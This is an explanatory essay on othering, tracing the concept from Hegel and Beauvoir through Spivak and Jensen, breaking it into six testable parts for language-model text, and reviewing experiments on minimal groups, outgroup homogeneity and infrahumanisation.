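# Othering: How People Set Groups Apart, and Whether Language Models Do the Same in Their Text

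## What othering means and how a language model writes about people

Othering means treating a person or group as outside "us", in thought, speech or writing, usually as lesser or strange. Philosophers and critics of empire developed the idea in the twentieth century to describe how men wrote about women and how colonial officials wrote about the people they ruled. Its use has since spread widely. *Othering in the nursing context* applies it to "problematic" patients and colleagues on a hospital ward, and *I'm Not Here to Teach You How to Be Gay* applies it to couples in therapy. Computer scientists also use it to detect hate speech and, more recently, to examine what language models (the programs behind chatbots) write about people from different groups.

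A much-quoted informal definition describes a person or group becoming "mentally classified" as "not one of us", which makes them easier to dismiss. It probably comes from a 2011 blog, *There Are No Others*, though this is unconfirmed. Verywell Mind's *what is othering*, a popular explainer, includes a similar thought, "they are not one of us". This wording treats othering as something that happens entirely in a person's mind. Most scholarly definitions don't, which matters when the text comes from a machine.

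### A short history of the idea

The idea of othering goes back to Hegel, who argued in 1807 that a self comes to know itself partly by meeting what it is not. Simone de Beauvoir applied this idea to men and women in *The Second Sex* (1949). In her account, men are the norm and women are the Other, against whom men define themselves. She thought the habit was older than any conflict between the sexes, since myths paired Sun with Moon and Day with Night before anyone attached a female element to either pair. She wrote that "otherness is a fundamental category of human thought", as translated by the philosopher Brons in *Othering, an Analysis*.

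Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978) applied the argument to geography. In Said's account, European writers had built an "Orient" that was alien yet thoroughly familiar, like a play put on by Europeans for Europeans.

Philosophers had occasionally used the word "othering" since the 1920s, but the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak was the first to use it systematically, in "The Rani of Sirmur", a 1985 essay on British colonial archives. In *Othering, identity formation and agency*, the sociologist Jensen (2011) draws three dimensions of othering from letters that Spivak read in those archives. The first is power, as when a captain rides around the Himalayan region of Sirmur so that its people will know "who they are subject to". The second is moral worth, as when a general writes that the highlanders have the brutality of a ruder age and the treachery of the modern one, with the virtues of neither.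 The third is who gets to have knowledge, as when the East India Company's Board of Control argues for keeping knowledge and technology from the Indian Army. This third dimension is easy to overlook because the letter contains no insult.

Jensen defines othering as the "discursive processes" (ways of talking and writing) by which powerful groups "define subordinate groups into existence in a reductionist way" and attach problematic or inferior traits to them. Jensen also criticises the concept for making othered people look passive. During fieldwork at Danish youth clubs and a school project, Jensen interviewed 23 young men from ethnic minorities, some of whom had turned the stereotype into an asset. One combined his stigmatised postcode with the name of the rapper 50 Cent and called himself "8210-cent" online. Others refused the role and insisted that they were normal, although none of them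 called himself a Dane.

Writing in 2015, Brons added two distinctions. In crude othering, people just assert the difference: men are rational, women aren't. In what Brons calls sophisticated othering they argue their way to it, and the argument begins by assuming that the other person is like oneself. Brons's example is a Muslim teenager who learned that Brons was an atheist and concluded that Brons had no morals at all. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

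- My moral beliefs are religious beliefs.
- So moral beliefs in general are religious beliefs.
- This person has no religious beliefs.
- So this person has no moral beliefs.

The mistake is in the second line. Brons points out that as an idea spreads, people easily forget such an argument and remember only its conclusion. Anyone who studies finished text, whether a person or a language model wrote it, will mostly see conclusions.

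The other distinction is between treating outsiders as inferior, which is more usual, and treating them as radically alien. Some scholars have claimed that speakers of classical Chinese or Yucatec Maya think in terms of stuffs instead of objects, because nouns in those languages behave a little like the English word "water". Brons thinks these scholars needed a very foreign mind as evidence for a theory and weren't looking down on anyone. Othering is therefore common with contempt but possible without it, so a test for contempt alone will miss cases.

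The broadest definition comes from the legal scholar john a. powell, who writes his name in lower case, and Stephen Menendian. Their 2016 article in the journal *Othering & Belonging* defines othering as the "dynamics, processes, and structures" that produce marginality and lasting inequality between groups. In their later book, *Belonging without Othering*, they add that these deny people full membership of society and human dignity, and may work "consciously or unconsciously". They stress that no trait makes a group the natural outsider, so a majority or a rich minority can be the other. This definition is so broad that they can connect othering with nearly every large problem in the world, including climate change. A concept that covers so much is hard to test until somebody divides it into narrower ones.

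These authors disagree about who does the othering. Jensen says a powerful group does it, Brons says a self does it when it encounters another, and powell and Menendian say a structure can do it without anyone intending it. A language model easily fits powell and Menendian's definition. It fits Jensen's only indirectly, through the people whose writing it was trained on.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

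Suppose an office full of people in their twenties hires Ruth, who is 61.

A colleague who notices that Ruth is older than everyone else is categorising her. In its teaching material, the Montreal Holocaust Museum describes categorising as the way brains cope with complex information, and sees nothing wrong with recognising that people differ. If the colleague then assumes that Ruth will be slow with new software, that is a stereotype, a trait widely associated with a group. Assuming that she is wise would also be a stereotype. If the colleague then feels reluctant to share a project with her, that is prejudice, a feeling or judgement against someone because of their group.

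Othering has set in when the team starts to discuss how "they" think and what "they" find difficult, and asks Ruth about older customers but never about the database. The team now treats her as an example of older people. This is close to the museum's description of the final stage, in which others see a person only as a member of "their" group, without characteristics, ideas or desires of her own.

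The team may be very fond of Ruth throughout. *Othering*, a glossary entry from the German university FAU, also applies the term to portrayals that exoticise people in a supposedly positive way but still class them as not belonging. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) applies the idea to chatbot replies to people in distress. It draws on earlier research on "compassionate othering", in which medical students made sense of a refugee patient's circumstances through stories about migration. The students' sympathy may have been real, but it can still obscure the patient's own account.

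### Six parts that evidence can test

The definitions overlap enough to yield six parts, each of which leaves traces in text. No one author lists exactly these six.

1. Drawing a boundary. Somebody sorts people into "us" and "them", which experiments have found people will do on very slight grounds. In writing, pronouns are the plainest trace. *The Enemy Among Us* (2018) built a hate-speech detector around "we" and "they" language, with phrases such as "get them out".

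2. Naming one side and leaving the other as the default. Linguists call this markedness. "Lioness" carries an ending that "lion" lacks, and "lion" can serve for the whole species. Social groups work in a similar way: people say "male nurse" and "woman engineer" because they take the opposite for granted. An unmarked group is the one that goes without saying, which in much English text means white and male. Utrecht University has a glossary entry, taken from a 2021 textbook by Kim and Penry Williams, in which othering usually works by establishing the self as "normal, natural, and unmarked". *Othering in the context of migration* gives the case of the "non-migrant", a category with no particular associations, whose members others see in finer detail, whereas the "migrant" arrives with the associations already attached. The unmarked side still depends on the marked one. As powell and Menendian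 put it, "white" acquires its meaning in relation to "Black".

3. Seeing the outsiders as alike. Psychologists' term for the impression is perceived homogeneity. In text it would show up as less variety: the same few plots, jobs and adjectives whenever a certain group comes up.

4. Giving them a fixed nature. This is essentialism, the belief that members of a group share an inner something that explains what they do. Ruth dislikes the new software because it is bad software, or because older people are like that. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) reports the psychologist Nick Haslam's view that such beliefs are a necessary component of dehumanisation, the perception of people as less than fully human.

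5. Valuing them less. Insults belong here, and so do pity and low expectations. Treating one's own group especially well (ingroup favouritism) is a different thing from treating another group badly (outgroup hostility), and a study that measures only the gap between the two groups can't tell which of them it has found.

6. Speaking about them from outside. One group describes and another gets described. This is the matter of Spivak's third letter, and NYU Press' *Othering* finds it in film, where the camera centres some characters and obscures others. One of the young men in Jensen's study understood it perfectly well. He played a talk-show host, told the visiting sociologist that he had five seconds, and demanded to know what he wanted to say "about these young people here".

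The nursing analysis arranges similar elements as a sequence: a dominant standard, a contrast with those who don't meet it, and then exclusion, which reinforces the standard. A single piece of writing can't show a sequence, so for text it is better to look for each of the six elements separately. Some are weaker evidence of othering than others. The first alone is only categorisation, and the fifth alone may be plain prejudice. The evidence is strong when several elements appear together in text about one group but are missing from text about another group produced under otherwise identical conditions. Without that comparison, a bland or repetitive paragraph about Nigerian women may only reflect how the writer describes every group.

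### How a language model produces text about a person

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that it could add next. Developers train it on a large amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to make the words people actually wrote more probable. This procedure doesn't separate facts about the world from habits of description. If writers often write "female pilot" but rarely "male pilot", a model that predicts their writing well has to reproduce that imbalance.

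This first stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with good answers, and on judgements about which of several answers is best. This second stage, called instruction tuning, produces the instruction-tuned models that people use as chatbots. Developers use it to discourage insults, so it acts most directly on the fifth part of othering. Only measurement can show whether it has much effect on the other five.

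The text a user supplies is the prompt, and small choices in its wording affect what the model writes. A request for "a story about a surgeon" leaves sex, race and age open, and the model fills them in. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in model output, reports that vague prompts like this tend to produce text about majority groups, and that text about minority identities is more predictable than other text. Those two findings correspond to the second and third parts of othering.

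A prompt can also ask for a persona, which is a description or voice for an imagined person of a stated identity. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions for personas from various demographic groups. It counted marked words (those that set one group's descriptions apart from the rest) and measured how much the descriptions varied in meaning. It found systematic differences between groups on both measures.

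Ask a model the same thing twice and the answers usually differ, because the program draws each word at random according to the probabilities. A setting, the temperature $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives candidate word $i$ a score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The surgeon picked up" and the only candidates for the next word are "his", with an invented score of 2, and "her", with an invented score of 1. At $T = 1$, "her" comes up 27% of the time. This falls to 19% at $T = 0.7$ and to less than 1% at $T = 0.2$, so a low temperature can turn a mild lean in the scores into nearly a rule. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) ran four companies' flagship models at a temperature of 0.7 and a "top p" of 0.9, which keeps only the likeliest words that together make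 up 90% of the probability. Those are ordinary choices, but a finding about how varied a model's writing is applies to those settings and may shift at others.

To compare thousands of such texts, researchers turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity scores how closely two of them agree:

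$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A high average score among stories about one group suggests that the stories resemble each other, but a word they all share, such as the group's name, can raise the score by itself.

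### The question

None of this requires the model to have a mind or belong to a group. Some critics think the comparison with human othering fails because the model has no ingroup, an objection that needs an answer alongside the evidence on "we" and "they" sentences. But text can carry a pattern whatever produced it. The words "skin colour" on a box of pale pink sticking plasters make one group the default, even though the box has no opinion. For language models, the question is whether the six parts of othering appear more when they write about some groups than others, and whether these are the groups that human writers set apart.

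A difference in how a model writes about two groups isn't enough to show othering. *Unequal Voices* (2025), which cites Jensen's article, used three methods to show that models write identifiably different text in queer and non-queer contexts. Some difference is expected, since queer people's lives differ in some respects from other people's, and a model that wrote about everyone identically would leave something out. A test for othering needs to measure whether the text reduces queer people's lives to those differences.

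## Experiments on how people divide others into us and them

Real groups have histories, which make it hard to tell why their members treat outsiders differently. If a farmer refuses to trade with the next village, the cause could be an old theft, competition over water, or simply that those people live in the next village. In the late 1960s, social psychologists began to avoid this problem by creating groups with no history.

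Rabbie and Horwitz ran one of the first of these experiments in 1969, as Brown recounts in the textbook *Prejudice*. They randomly split Dutch schoolchildren, all strangers to each other, into groups of four labelled "green" and "blue". Some of the children then learned that one group would get new transistor radios and the other wouldn't, based on a coin toss. These children rated members of their own group more favourably than members of the other. Children who had only the labels seemed to show no bias, so Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that people must share a fate as well as a label to favour their own group. They later withdrew this conclusion because a larger control group showed some bias from the label alone.

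### The minimal group experiments

Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) went further and removed nearly everything that makes a group a group. Psychologists call their method the minimal group paradigm. It went like this:

1. Schoolboys aged 14 and 15 looked at pairs of abstract paintings and said which they preferred. In another version they guessed how many dots were on a screen.
2. The experimenter told each boy privately that he belonged to, say, the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", after the two painters. The boys thought this followed from their answers, but it was random.
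3. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet. Every page offered a row of paired numbers, and he had to choose one pair. One number was a reward for "member 74 of the Klee group", for example, and the other was for "member 44 of the Kandinsky group".
4. The points stood for real money. A boy could never award any to himself.

*Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, a meta-analysis across 18 societies, lists the conditions that make a group minimal. The members never meet, nobody knows who else belongs, the way people are sorted has no logical bearing on the task, and the choices have real consequences for the groups but not for the person choosing. Under these conditions, participants have no obvious reason to care which group another person is in.

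In one matrix, the two rewards always added up to 23, and the options ranged from 18 for one recipient and 5 for the other to the reverse. Most boys still favoured their own group. Their average choice lay between 14 against 9 and 13 against 10, well short of the 18 against 5 available. Brown concludes from this and later experiments that people usually make some effort to be fair but reliably give their own group more.

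### One matrix worked through

A different matrix tests whether people want their group to have a lot or to have more than the others. Take a boy in the Kandinsky group. The first pair gives the Kandinsky recipient 19 points and the Klee recipient 25. Each step along the row takes one point from Kandinsky and two from Klee, so after $k$ steps

$$\text{own} = 19 - k, \qquad \text{other} = 25 - 2k, \qquad \text{own} - \text{other} = k - 6$$

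where $k$ runs from 0 to 12. Five of the thirteen choices look like this:

| Steps | Own group gets | Other group gets | Total paid out | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 3 | 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

*The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* names the strategies that such matrices can distinguish. A boy who wants the most for his own side (maximum ingroup profit) would choose the first pair, as would one who wants the largest total for the two groups (maximum joint profit). One who wants parity would choose 13 each. One who wants to get as far ahead of the other group as possible (maximum difference) would choose the last pair, even though his own side then gets only 7.

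The average choice fell between 13 points for each group and 12 for the boy's own group against 11 for the other. Brown points out that the boy's own group therefore got six or seven points fewer than it could have. This meant less money for his group, but it ended up slightly ahead of the other.

This average alone doesn't prove much, because a boy who wanted only fairness would also give up six points by choosing 13 each. The booklet separates the motives by showing the same numbers again with the groups swapped, so that the boy's own side now has the row that runs from 25 down to 1. A boy who wants equality still chooses 13 each, and a boy who wants the most points for his side takes the first pair in both versions. Only a boy who wants a lead is drawn towards opposite ends of the row, because his side's biggest lead comes from the last pair in the first version and the first pair in the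 second. Researchers use the gap between the two choices to measure how strongly a strategy influences them. According to Brown, minimal group studies have consistently found a pull towards a bigger difference.

Tajfel had already drawn this conclusion in 1970 in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, a Scientific American article for a general audience. Its subtitle reads in part, "apparently the mere fact of division into groups is enough to trigger discriminatory behavior".

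Critics have questioned whether merely sorting people into groups is enough to produce favouritism. Bornstein and colleagues (1983) replaced Tajfel's matrices with an answer sheet that separated the options more cleanly, and did not find consistent favouritism. Gaertner and Insko (2001) later found it with the same answer sheet, as long as the task didn't remind people that discriminating is wrong. The number of groups may matter too. *The minimal group paradigm*, a preliminary study that sorted people into three groups instead of two, found no discrimination, perhaps because three groups don't suggest "us versus them" so readily.

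*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) criticises more broadly how textbooks use the experiments. Outside a laboratory, people share things out by merit, need or past favours. The minimal group procedure removes all of these, so the group label is the only information participants have. They also know they are in an experiment and may guess what it is about. Lönnqvist accuses the researchers behind some other famous studies of wrongdoing, but not Tajfel. This distinction seems right. The effect is real, but it shows what people do with a label when they have almost nothing else to go on.

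### Why people favour a group they have just joined

Tajfel and Turner explained this in 1979 with social identity theory. People base part of their view of themselves on the groups they belong to, and they want that view to be good. Because they judge a group only by comparing it with others, they try to make their own come out ahead. This explains why a boy in the Kandinsky group might accept a smaller sum for his group if it still gets more than the Klee group.

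If this is right, discriminating should make people feel better about themselves. Lemyre found support for this in a minimal group experiment, where the chance to discriminate restored participants' self-esteem. Rubin and Hewstone reviewed the research in 1998 and found little support for the reverse prediction, that people with low self-esteem discriminate more.

Low-status groups are also a problem for the theory, since they have the most to gain from a flattering comparison. In an experiment by Sachdev and Bourhis (1987), which Brown describes, some groups learned that they were better or worse than the other group at a creative task. High-status and equal-status groups then rated themselves as more creative on a new task, while low-status groups tended to favour the other group. Tajfel and Turner allowed for this by expecting people in a low-status group to try to leave it, or to look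 for another standard on which it does well, before they challenged the ranking itself.

Turner and colleagues developed self-categorisation theory in the 1980s to explain something that social identity theory had mostly taken for granted, namely how people come to think in terms of a particular group in the first place. The same woman can think of herself as Anna, as a nurse, as a Dane or as a human being. The theory holds that she will tend to use whichever category best fits the differences in front of her. Turner expressed this as a ratio:

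$$\text{meta-contrast} = \frac{\text{average difference between the groups}}{\text{average difference within a group}}$$

Suppose three nurses rate a new rota at 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, and three managers rate it at 7, 8 and 9. The average difference between a nurse and a manager is 6 and the average difference between two nurses is 4/3, so the ratio is 4.5, and everyone in the meeting will probably start thinking in terms of nurses and managers. If the managers had rated it at 3, 4 and 5, the ratio would be only 1.5, and people might be more likely to see six individuals. Once people think in terms of a category, they see themselves and others as interchangeable examples of it, which Turner called depersonalisation. It applies to one's own group too, and it doesn't imply contempt.

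An experiment with coloured pens shows how easily the category people use to divide others can change. Deschamps and Doise (1978) had boys and girls play games around a table, with the boys on two sides and the girls on the other two. Each sex thought it had done better. In another condition, the experimenters gave red pens to the boys on one side and the girls next to them, gave blue pens to the rest, and casually remarked that there was now a group of Reds and a group of Blues. The bias between boys and girls disappeared. But adding a second category doesn't always have this effect. When Brewer and colleagues (1987) asked Cantonese children in Hong Kong how much they would like various imaginary children, the answers depended mostly on gender. The children liked Cantonese children of the opposite sex no better than Indian children of their own.

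### The rival explanation: people expect favours in return

Toshio Yamagishi and others proposed that favouritism in these experiments has less to do with identity than with mutual help. In their theory, called bounded generalised reciprocity, people assume that members of a group look after each other, and they help their own group because they expect some other member to help them.

The boys in Tajfel's experiment could not award money to themselves, but self-interest could still have led them to favour their own group. While a boy in the Kandinsky group was allocating money to others, one of them might have been deciding how much he would get. If he expected the other Kandinsky boys to favour him, he had a reason to favour them in return. Karp and colleagues (1993) tested this explanation by telling some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others did, and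 the favouritism disappeared among those participants.

The best evidence on how far this explanation reaches comes from Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people could pay a cost to benefit someone else. It reports its results as $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{ingroup}} - M_{\text{outgroup}}}{SD}$$

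Overall, people cooperated more with their own group, a small to medium effect ($d = 0.32$). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with an ingroup member cooperates more than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The effect was larger, at 0.42, in games where each player's result depended on the other's choice. It fell to 0.19 in games where one person handed out money and the other couldn't respond. Favouritism was also stronger when both sides knew each other's group than when only one did. These results fit the reciprocity account, because people can return a favour only if they are in a position to do so and know that you belong to their group. Expected favours explain much of the effect, but something closer to identity probably explains the favouritism that remains when the other person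 can't respond.

A language model has no self-esteem to protect and gains nothing in return for favouring a group, so any favouritism in its text more likely comes from its training data.

### How general the effect is

Pechar and Kranton (2016), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, complain that the evidence on minimal groups comes too often from students and from white, middle-class, Western samples. According to a summary of their review by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas in *Minimal Group Effect*, discrimination increases when people think they chose their group or share its fate, and when experimenters prompt them to think about loyalty or competition. Reminders of equality reduce it. High-status groups discriminate more in some experiments and less in others, but a review of 42 studies by Mullen and colleagues (1992), cited by Brown, found more ingroup bias in high-status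 groups overall.

In the widest recent test, *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) sorted 1,850 people into groups using a colour identification task. Each person then made dozens of choices between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player would get much more. Participants in every country favoured their own group. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the same group, so someone who was generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to their own group 53% of the time.

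That is a much bigger effect than the meta-analysis would suggest. One reason may be that participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, so their groups already had a brief history. The effect also varied a lot between countries, and was larger where governments were less effective, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected more favouritism in collectivist countries, where people depend more on close social ties, but found more in individualist ones. In an earlier comparison, Falk and colleagues (2014) also found more bias among American participants than among Japanese ones.

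An even wider test, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, proposes to recruit more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. It will compare bias towards a minimal group with bias towards a cousin and towards one's own nation. This should help show how closely the laboratory effect is related to people's real loyalties.

### Favouring one's own without hating anyone else

The boys in Tajfel's experiment gave the other group less, but they may not have disliked it. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that researchers had too often assumed that people who favor their own group are hostile to others. The assumption goes back at least to the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that loyalty within the group and contempt for outsiders "grow together". Brewer agrees instead with Gordon Allport, whose 1954 book held that attachment to one's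 own group comes first and is compatible with liking outsiders, ignoring them or hating them.

Brewer's best evidence comes from outside the laboratory, from her earlier study with Donald Campbell of what 30 ethnic groups in East Africa thought of one another. Nearly all of them rated themselves above all the others on qualities such as honesty and friendliness. But the correlation between a group's opinion of itself and the distance it kept from outsiders was about zero, whereas Sumner's theory predicted that the groups with the highest opinion of themselves would keep the greatest distance. One person summed up the general attitude as "we have our ways and they have their ways".

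Brewer also draws on minimal group experiments in which people had to share out something unpleasant. Participants would readily give their own group more money but were reluctant to give the other group more of something unpleasant, and the bias nearly vanished. Later experiments have not consistently found this difference, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, so the evidence looks weaker now than it did in 1999. But the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues supports her main point, because the gap in the cooperation experiments came from extra generosity to the ingroup and not from worse treatment of the outgroup.

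Favouring one's own group can disadvantage others even without any hostility towards them. Suppose Ruth's young colleagues never slight her but do each other small favours, such as passing on a tip about a vacancy or putting in a good word with the boss. Ruth will still fall behind. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With malice toward none*, conclude that helping an advantaged group produces unequal treatment more readily than harming a disadvantaged one does.

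Brewer thought that many of the more virulent forms of racism are probably hostility towards an outgroup, and that such hostility needn't involve any love for one's own group. She claimed that favouritism and hostility have separate causes, so the question is when the first leads to the second. This can happen when a group regards its own customs as the only right ones, since it will tend to look down on people who don't follow them. It can also happen when a group feels threatened. Duckitt and Mphuthing (1998) found that Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, with whom they perceived a conflict, but not towards English-speaking whites.

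Brewer suggests that shared goals can make relations between groups worse, because cooperating with outsiders requires trust, which group boundaries tend to limit. This goes against the usual advice to give rival groups a common project, and Brewer offers more theory than evidence for her suggestion.

People tend to favour their own group in games about sharing, but evidently not in every kind of encounter. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) used a game in which players could invest to take each other's resources or to protect their own. Across 51 nations, people invested more in these contests against members of their own group than against outsiders or strangers.

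### "They are all alike"

Dividing people into groups also affects how varied each group seems. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers, rival universities in New Jersey, a video of a young man making a simple choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. Some viewers thought he was from their own university and others thought he was from the rival one. They then estimated how many students at his university would make the same choice. Viewers generalised more readily from one man to a whole university when it was the rival one, especially if they had no strong expectations about the choice beforehand.

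People see the members of other groups as more alike than the members of their own, which is called the outgroup homogeneity effect. Park and Rothbart (1982) found it even among similar groups on one campus. They asked 90 members of sororities (American student societies for women) about their own sorority and two others, and every one judged her own the most varied.

People probably see more variety in their own group because they know more of its members. Linville, Fischer and Salovey (1989) asked people to imagine 100 members of a group and spread them along a scale, for example from very unfriendly to very friendly. One of their measures, the probability of differentiation, is the chance that two members drawn at random fall at different points. People spread their own group more widely when the groups differed in age or nationality, but not when the groups were men and women, who each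 know many members of the other group. Students also came to see more variety in their classmates over a term. A computer simulation that stored individual examples of each group in memory produced the same pattern, because fewer examples provide less variety. A student who knows only two pensioners, for instance, has met at most two degrees of friendliness in pensioners.

Familiarity can't fully explain the effect, however. Other researchers have found it between men and women, and the number of people someone knows in a group doesn't reliably predict how varied they think it is. According to self-categorisation theory, people usually compare outsiders with "us", which draws attention to what the outsiders have in common, but often compare members of their own group with each other. If this is right, making people compare the two groups directly should cause them to see both as more uniform,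 and Haslam and colleagues (1995) found that it did.

An experiment by Doise and colleagues (1978), also in Brown's textbook, shows the same mechanism in the choice of words. Children looked at photographs of three boys and then three girls, and ticked which of 24 adjectives applied to each. Half of them knew from the start that they would be judging both sexes. These children used more of the same adjectives within each sex, and more different adjectives for boys and girls, than the other half did, though both halves saw the same photographs. Asking for a description of several groups side by side may therefore exaggerate the differences between them, including when a chatbot writes the description.

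A 1989 meta-analysis by Mullen and Hu found that people's tendency to see other groups as more uniform than their own is small on average. The effect is less reliable in groups that experimenters have just invented than in real ones. It can also reverse. Simon and Brown (1987) found that members of a minority tended to see their own group as more uniform, perhaps because solidarity is useful to a group under threat. Rubin and Badea (2007) found that the effect also depends on the trait, since people see their own group as alike on the traits that define it. A nurse who says that all nurses are caring may be complimenting them without having a view on how much nurses vary.

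### Status

Some of the exceptions track a group's status and have little to do with whether the observer belongs to it. The Swiss psychologist Fabio Lorenzi-Cioldi argued that people tend to see a high-status group as a collection of distinct individuals and a low-status group as an aggregate of largely interchangeable members. Members of the low-status group may share this view. For instance, women as well as men would then see men as more varied than women.

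This leads to a different prediction about a writer who belongs to neither group. If people see uniformity only in outsiders, then text by Princeton students should make Rutgers students seem too uniform, and text by Rutgers students should do the same to Princeton students. There would be no particular reason to expect a model trained on equal amounts of both to portray either university's students as more uniform. But if everyone sees the low-status group as more uniform, mixing their writing won't cancel the error, and a model could learn it without having an ingroup. Lorenzi-Cioldi's account is therefore more useful for predicting what might appear in generated text, even though the outgroup effect is better known.

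Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002) gave some groups more power than others and found that members of the powerful groups actually behaved in more varied ways, and that observers noticed. People with power are freer to be eccentric because they don't have to be as careful about what others expect of them. So an impression that a low-status group is uniform may be partly accurate, at least about how its members behave when someone more powerful is present.

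## Experiments on why outsiders become easier to dismiss

People can favour their own group without hating anyone else, so favouritism alone doesn't explain how people go from seeing someone as an outsider to thinking that person matters less. Many psychologists think dehumanisation is the missing step. They have looked for it in brain scans, in the emotions people ascribe to outsiders, and in what people openly say about which groups are more "evolved". Critics think much of this evidence shows only ordinary dislike.

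### Liked but not respected

People also dismiss groups they like. Susan Fiske and colleagues offered an explanation in 2002 with the stereotype content model. In their account, people judge a group by whether it means well (warmth) and whether it can act on its intentions (competence). The two judgements combine into four kinds of feeling, which Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, illustrate with these groups:

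| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity: elderly people, disabled people | Pride: middle-class Americans, American Olympic athletes |
| Low warmth | Disgust: homeless people, drug addicts | Envy: rich people, business professionals |

Ruth, the 61-year-old in an office of people in their twenties, would probably fall in the top left corner. Her colleagues may wish her well and still never ask her about the database. As Harris and Fiske put it, pity "admits benign reactions but also disrespect". A flattering image can also set a group apart. This matters for generated text, where open insults are rare but positive stereotypes may not be.

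According to the model, people will dehumanise only the groups in the bottom left corner of the table, which are neither liked nor respected. Harris and Fiske tested this on ten Princeton undergraduates in a brain scanner. Each student looked at 48 photographs of the groups in the table, for six seconds each, and chose which of the four emotions each picture aroused. The researchers focused mainly on the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is usually more active when people think about a person than about an object.

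Pictures from three of the corners significantly raised activity in the prefrontal area, but pictures of homeless people and drug addicts did not. Those pictures also activated the amygdala, which earlier studies had linked to fear, more than the others did. Twelve more students looked at photographs of objects, and the disgusting ones (an overflowing toilet and some vomit) did not significantly raise prefrontal activity either.

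The students' brain response to the despised groups was weaker but still present, so it doesn't show that they saw homeless people as things. In the part of the prefrontal area that responded to all three of the other corners, the effect size for the despised groups was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the pitied groups and about 0.5 for the other two. Even this comparison is biased toward showing a weaker response to the despised groups, because the researchers had chosen that part for its response to the other three. With only ten people, chance can easily determine whether a result is statistically significant.

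The finding also doesn't extend to outsiders in general. Harris and Fiske mention other work in which the same area did respond when White participants looked at Black faces. If people see ordinary outsiders as somewhat less human, the effect must be milder than this.

### Fewer complex emotions

The Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues looked for a milder form, which they called infrahumanisation. They first asked students in Belgium and Tenerife what makes humans human. The most common answers were intelligence, language and what French speakers call *sentiments*, the emotions they think only people have. From this and later surveys, the researchers distinguished primary from secondary emotions. People think animals share primary emotions, such as fear, anger, surprise and pleasure, but lack secondary ones, such as hope, love, guilt and shame.

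If people see outsiders as slightly less human, they should attribute fewer secondary emotions to them but just as many primary ones. This should hold even for unpleasant secondary emotions such as guilt and shame. People who merely preferred their own group would attribute guilt to outsiders, but people who thought of it as a mark of humanity would attribute it to their own group.

Leyens and colleagues (2001), in *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions*, tested this on Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards, who have a history of mild conflict. Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues (2004), in *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, describe how one of the experiments worked:

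1. Participants answered questions about how strongly they identified with their region.
2. They received a list of 26 words, which included pleasant and unpleasant emotions of both kinds, "intelligence" and "talent", and some ordinary traits as filler.
3. Half of them picked about 12 words that were typical of their own group, and the other half did this for the other group.

The islanders and the mainlanders each picked more secondary emotions for themselves than for the other group, whether pleasant or unpleasant, but distributed primary emotions evenly. The islanders' lower status made no difference to this result. Status did matter for ratings of intelligence, as the mainlanders rated themselves higher while the islanders rated the two groups about equal. People may admit that another group is richer or better educated and still feel some deeper superiority. A South American immigrant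 told the researchers "we have something you do not have" after listing his own group's disadvantages.

People also make the connection when they have little time to think. In *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions* (Paladino, Leyens and colleagues, 2002), Belgian students sorted names and emotion words by pressing one of two keys. They took an average of 826 milliseconds when Belgian names shared a key with secondary emotions and North African names with primary ones, and 883 when the pairings were reversed, a medium to large effect ($d = 0.66$). The pleasant secondary emotions in this test were slightly more pleasant than the primary ones, so the researchers repeated it in Tenerife with unpleasant emotions and got nearly the same effect. Because the method measures both pairings at once, it can't show whether people are reluctant to link outsiders with secondary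 emotions such as guilt or merely quick to link them with primary ones such as rage.

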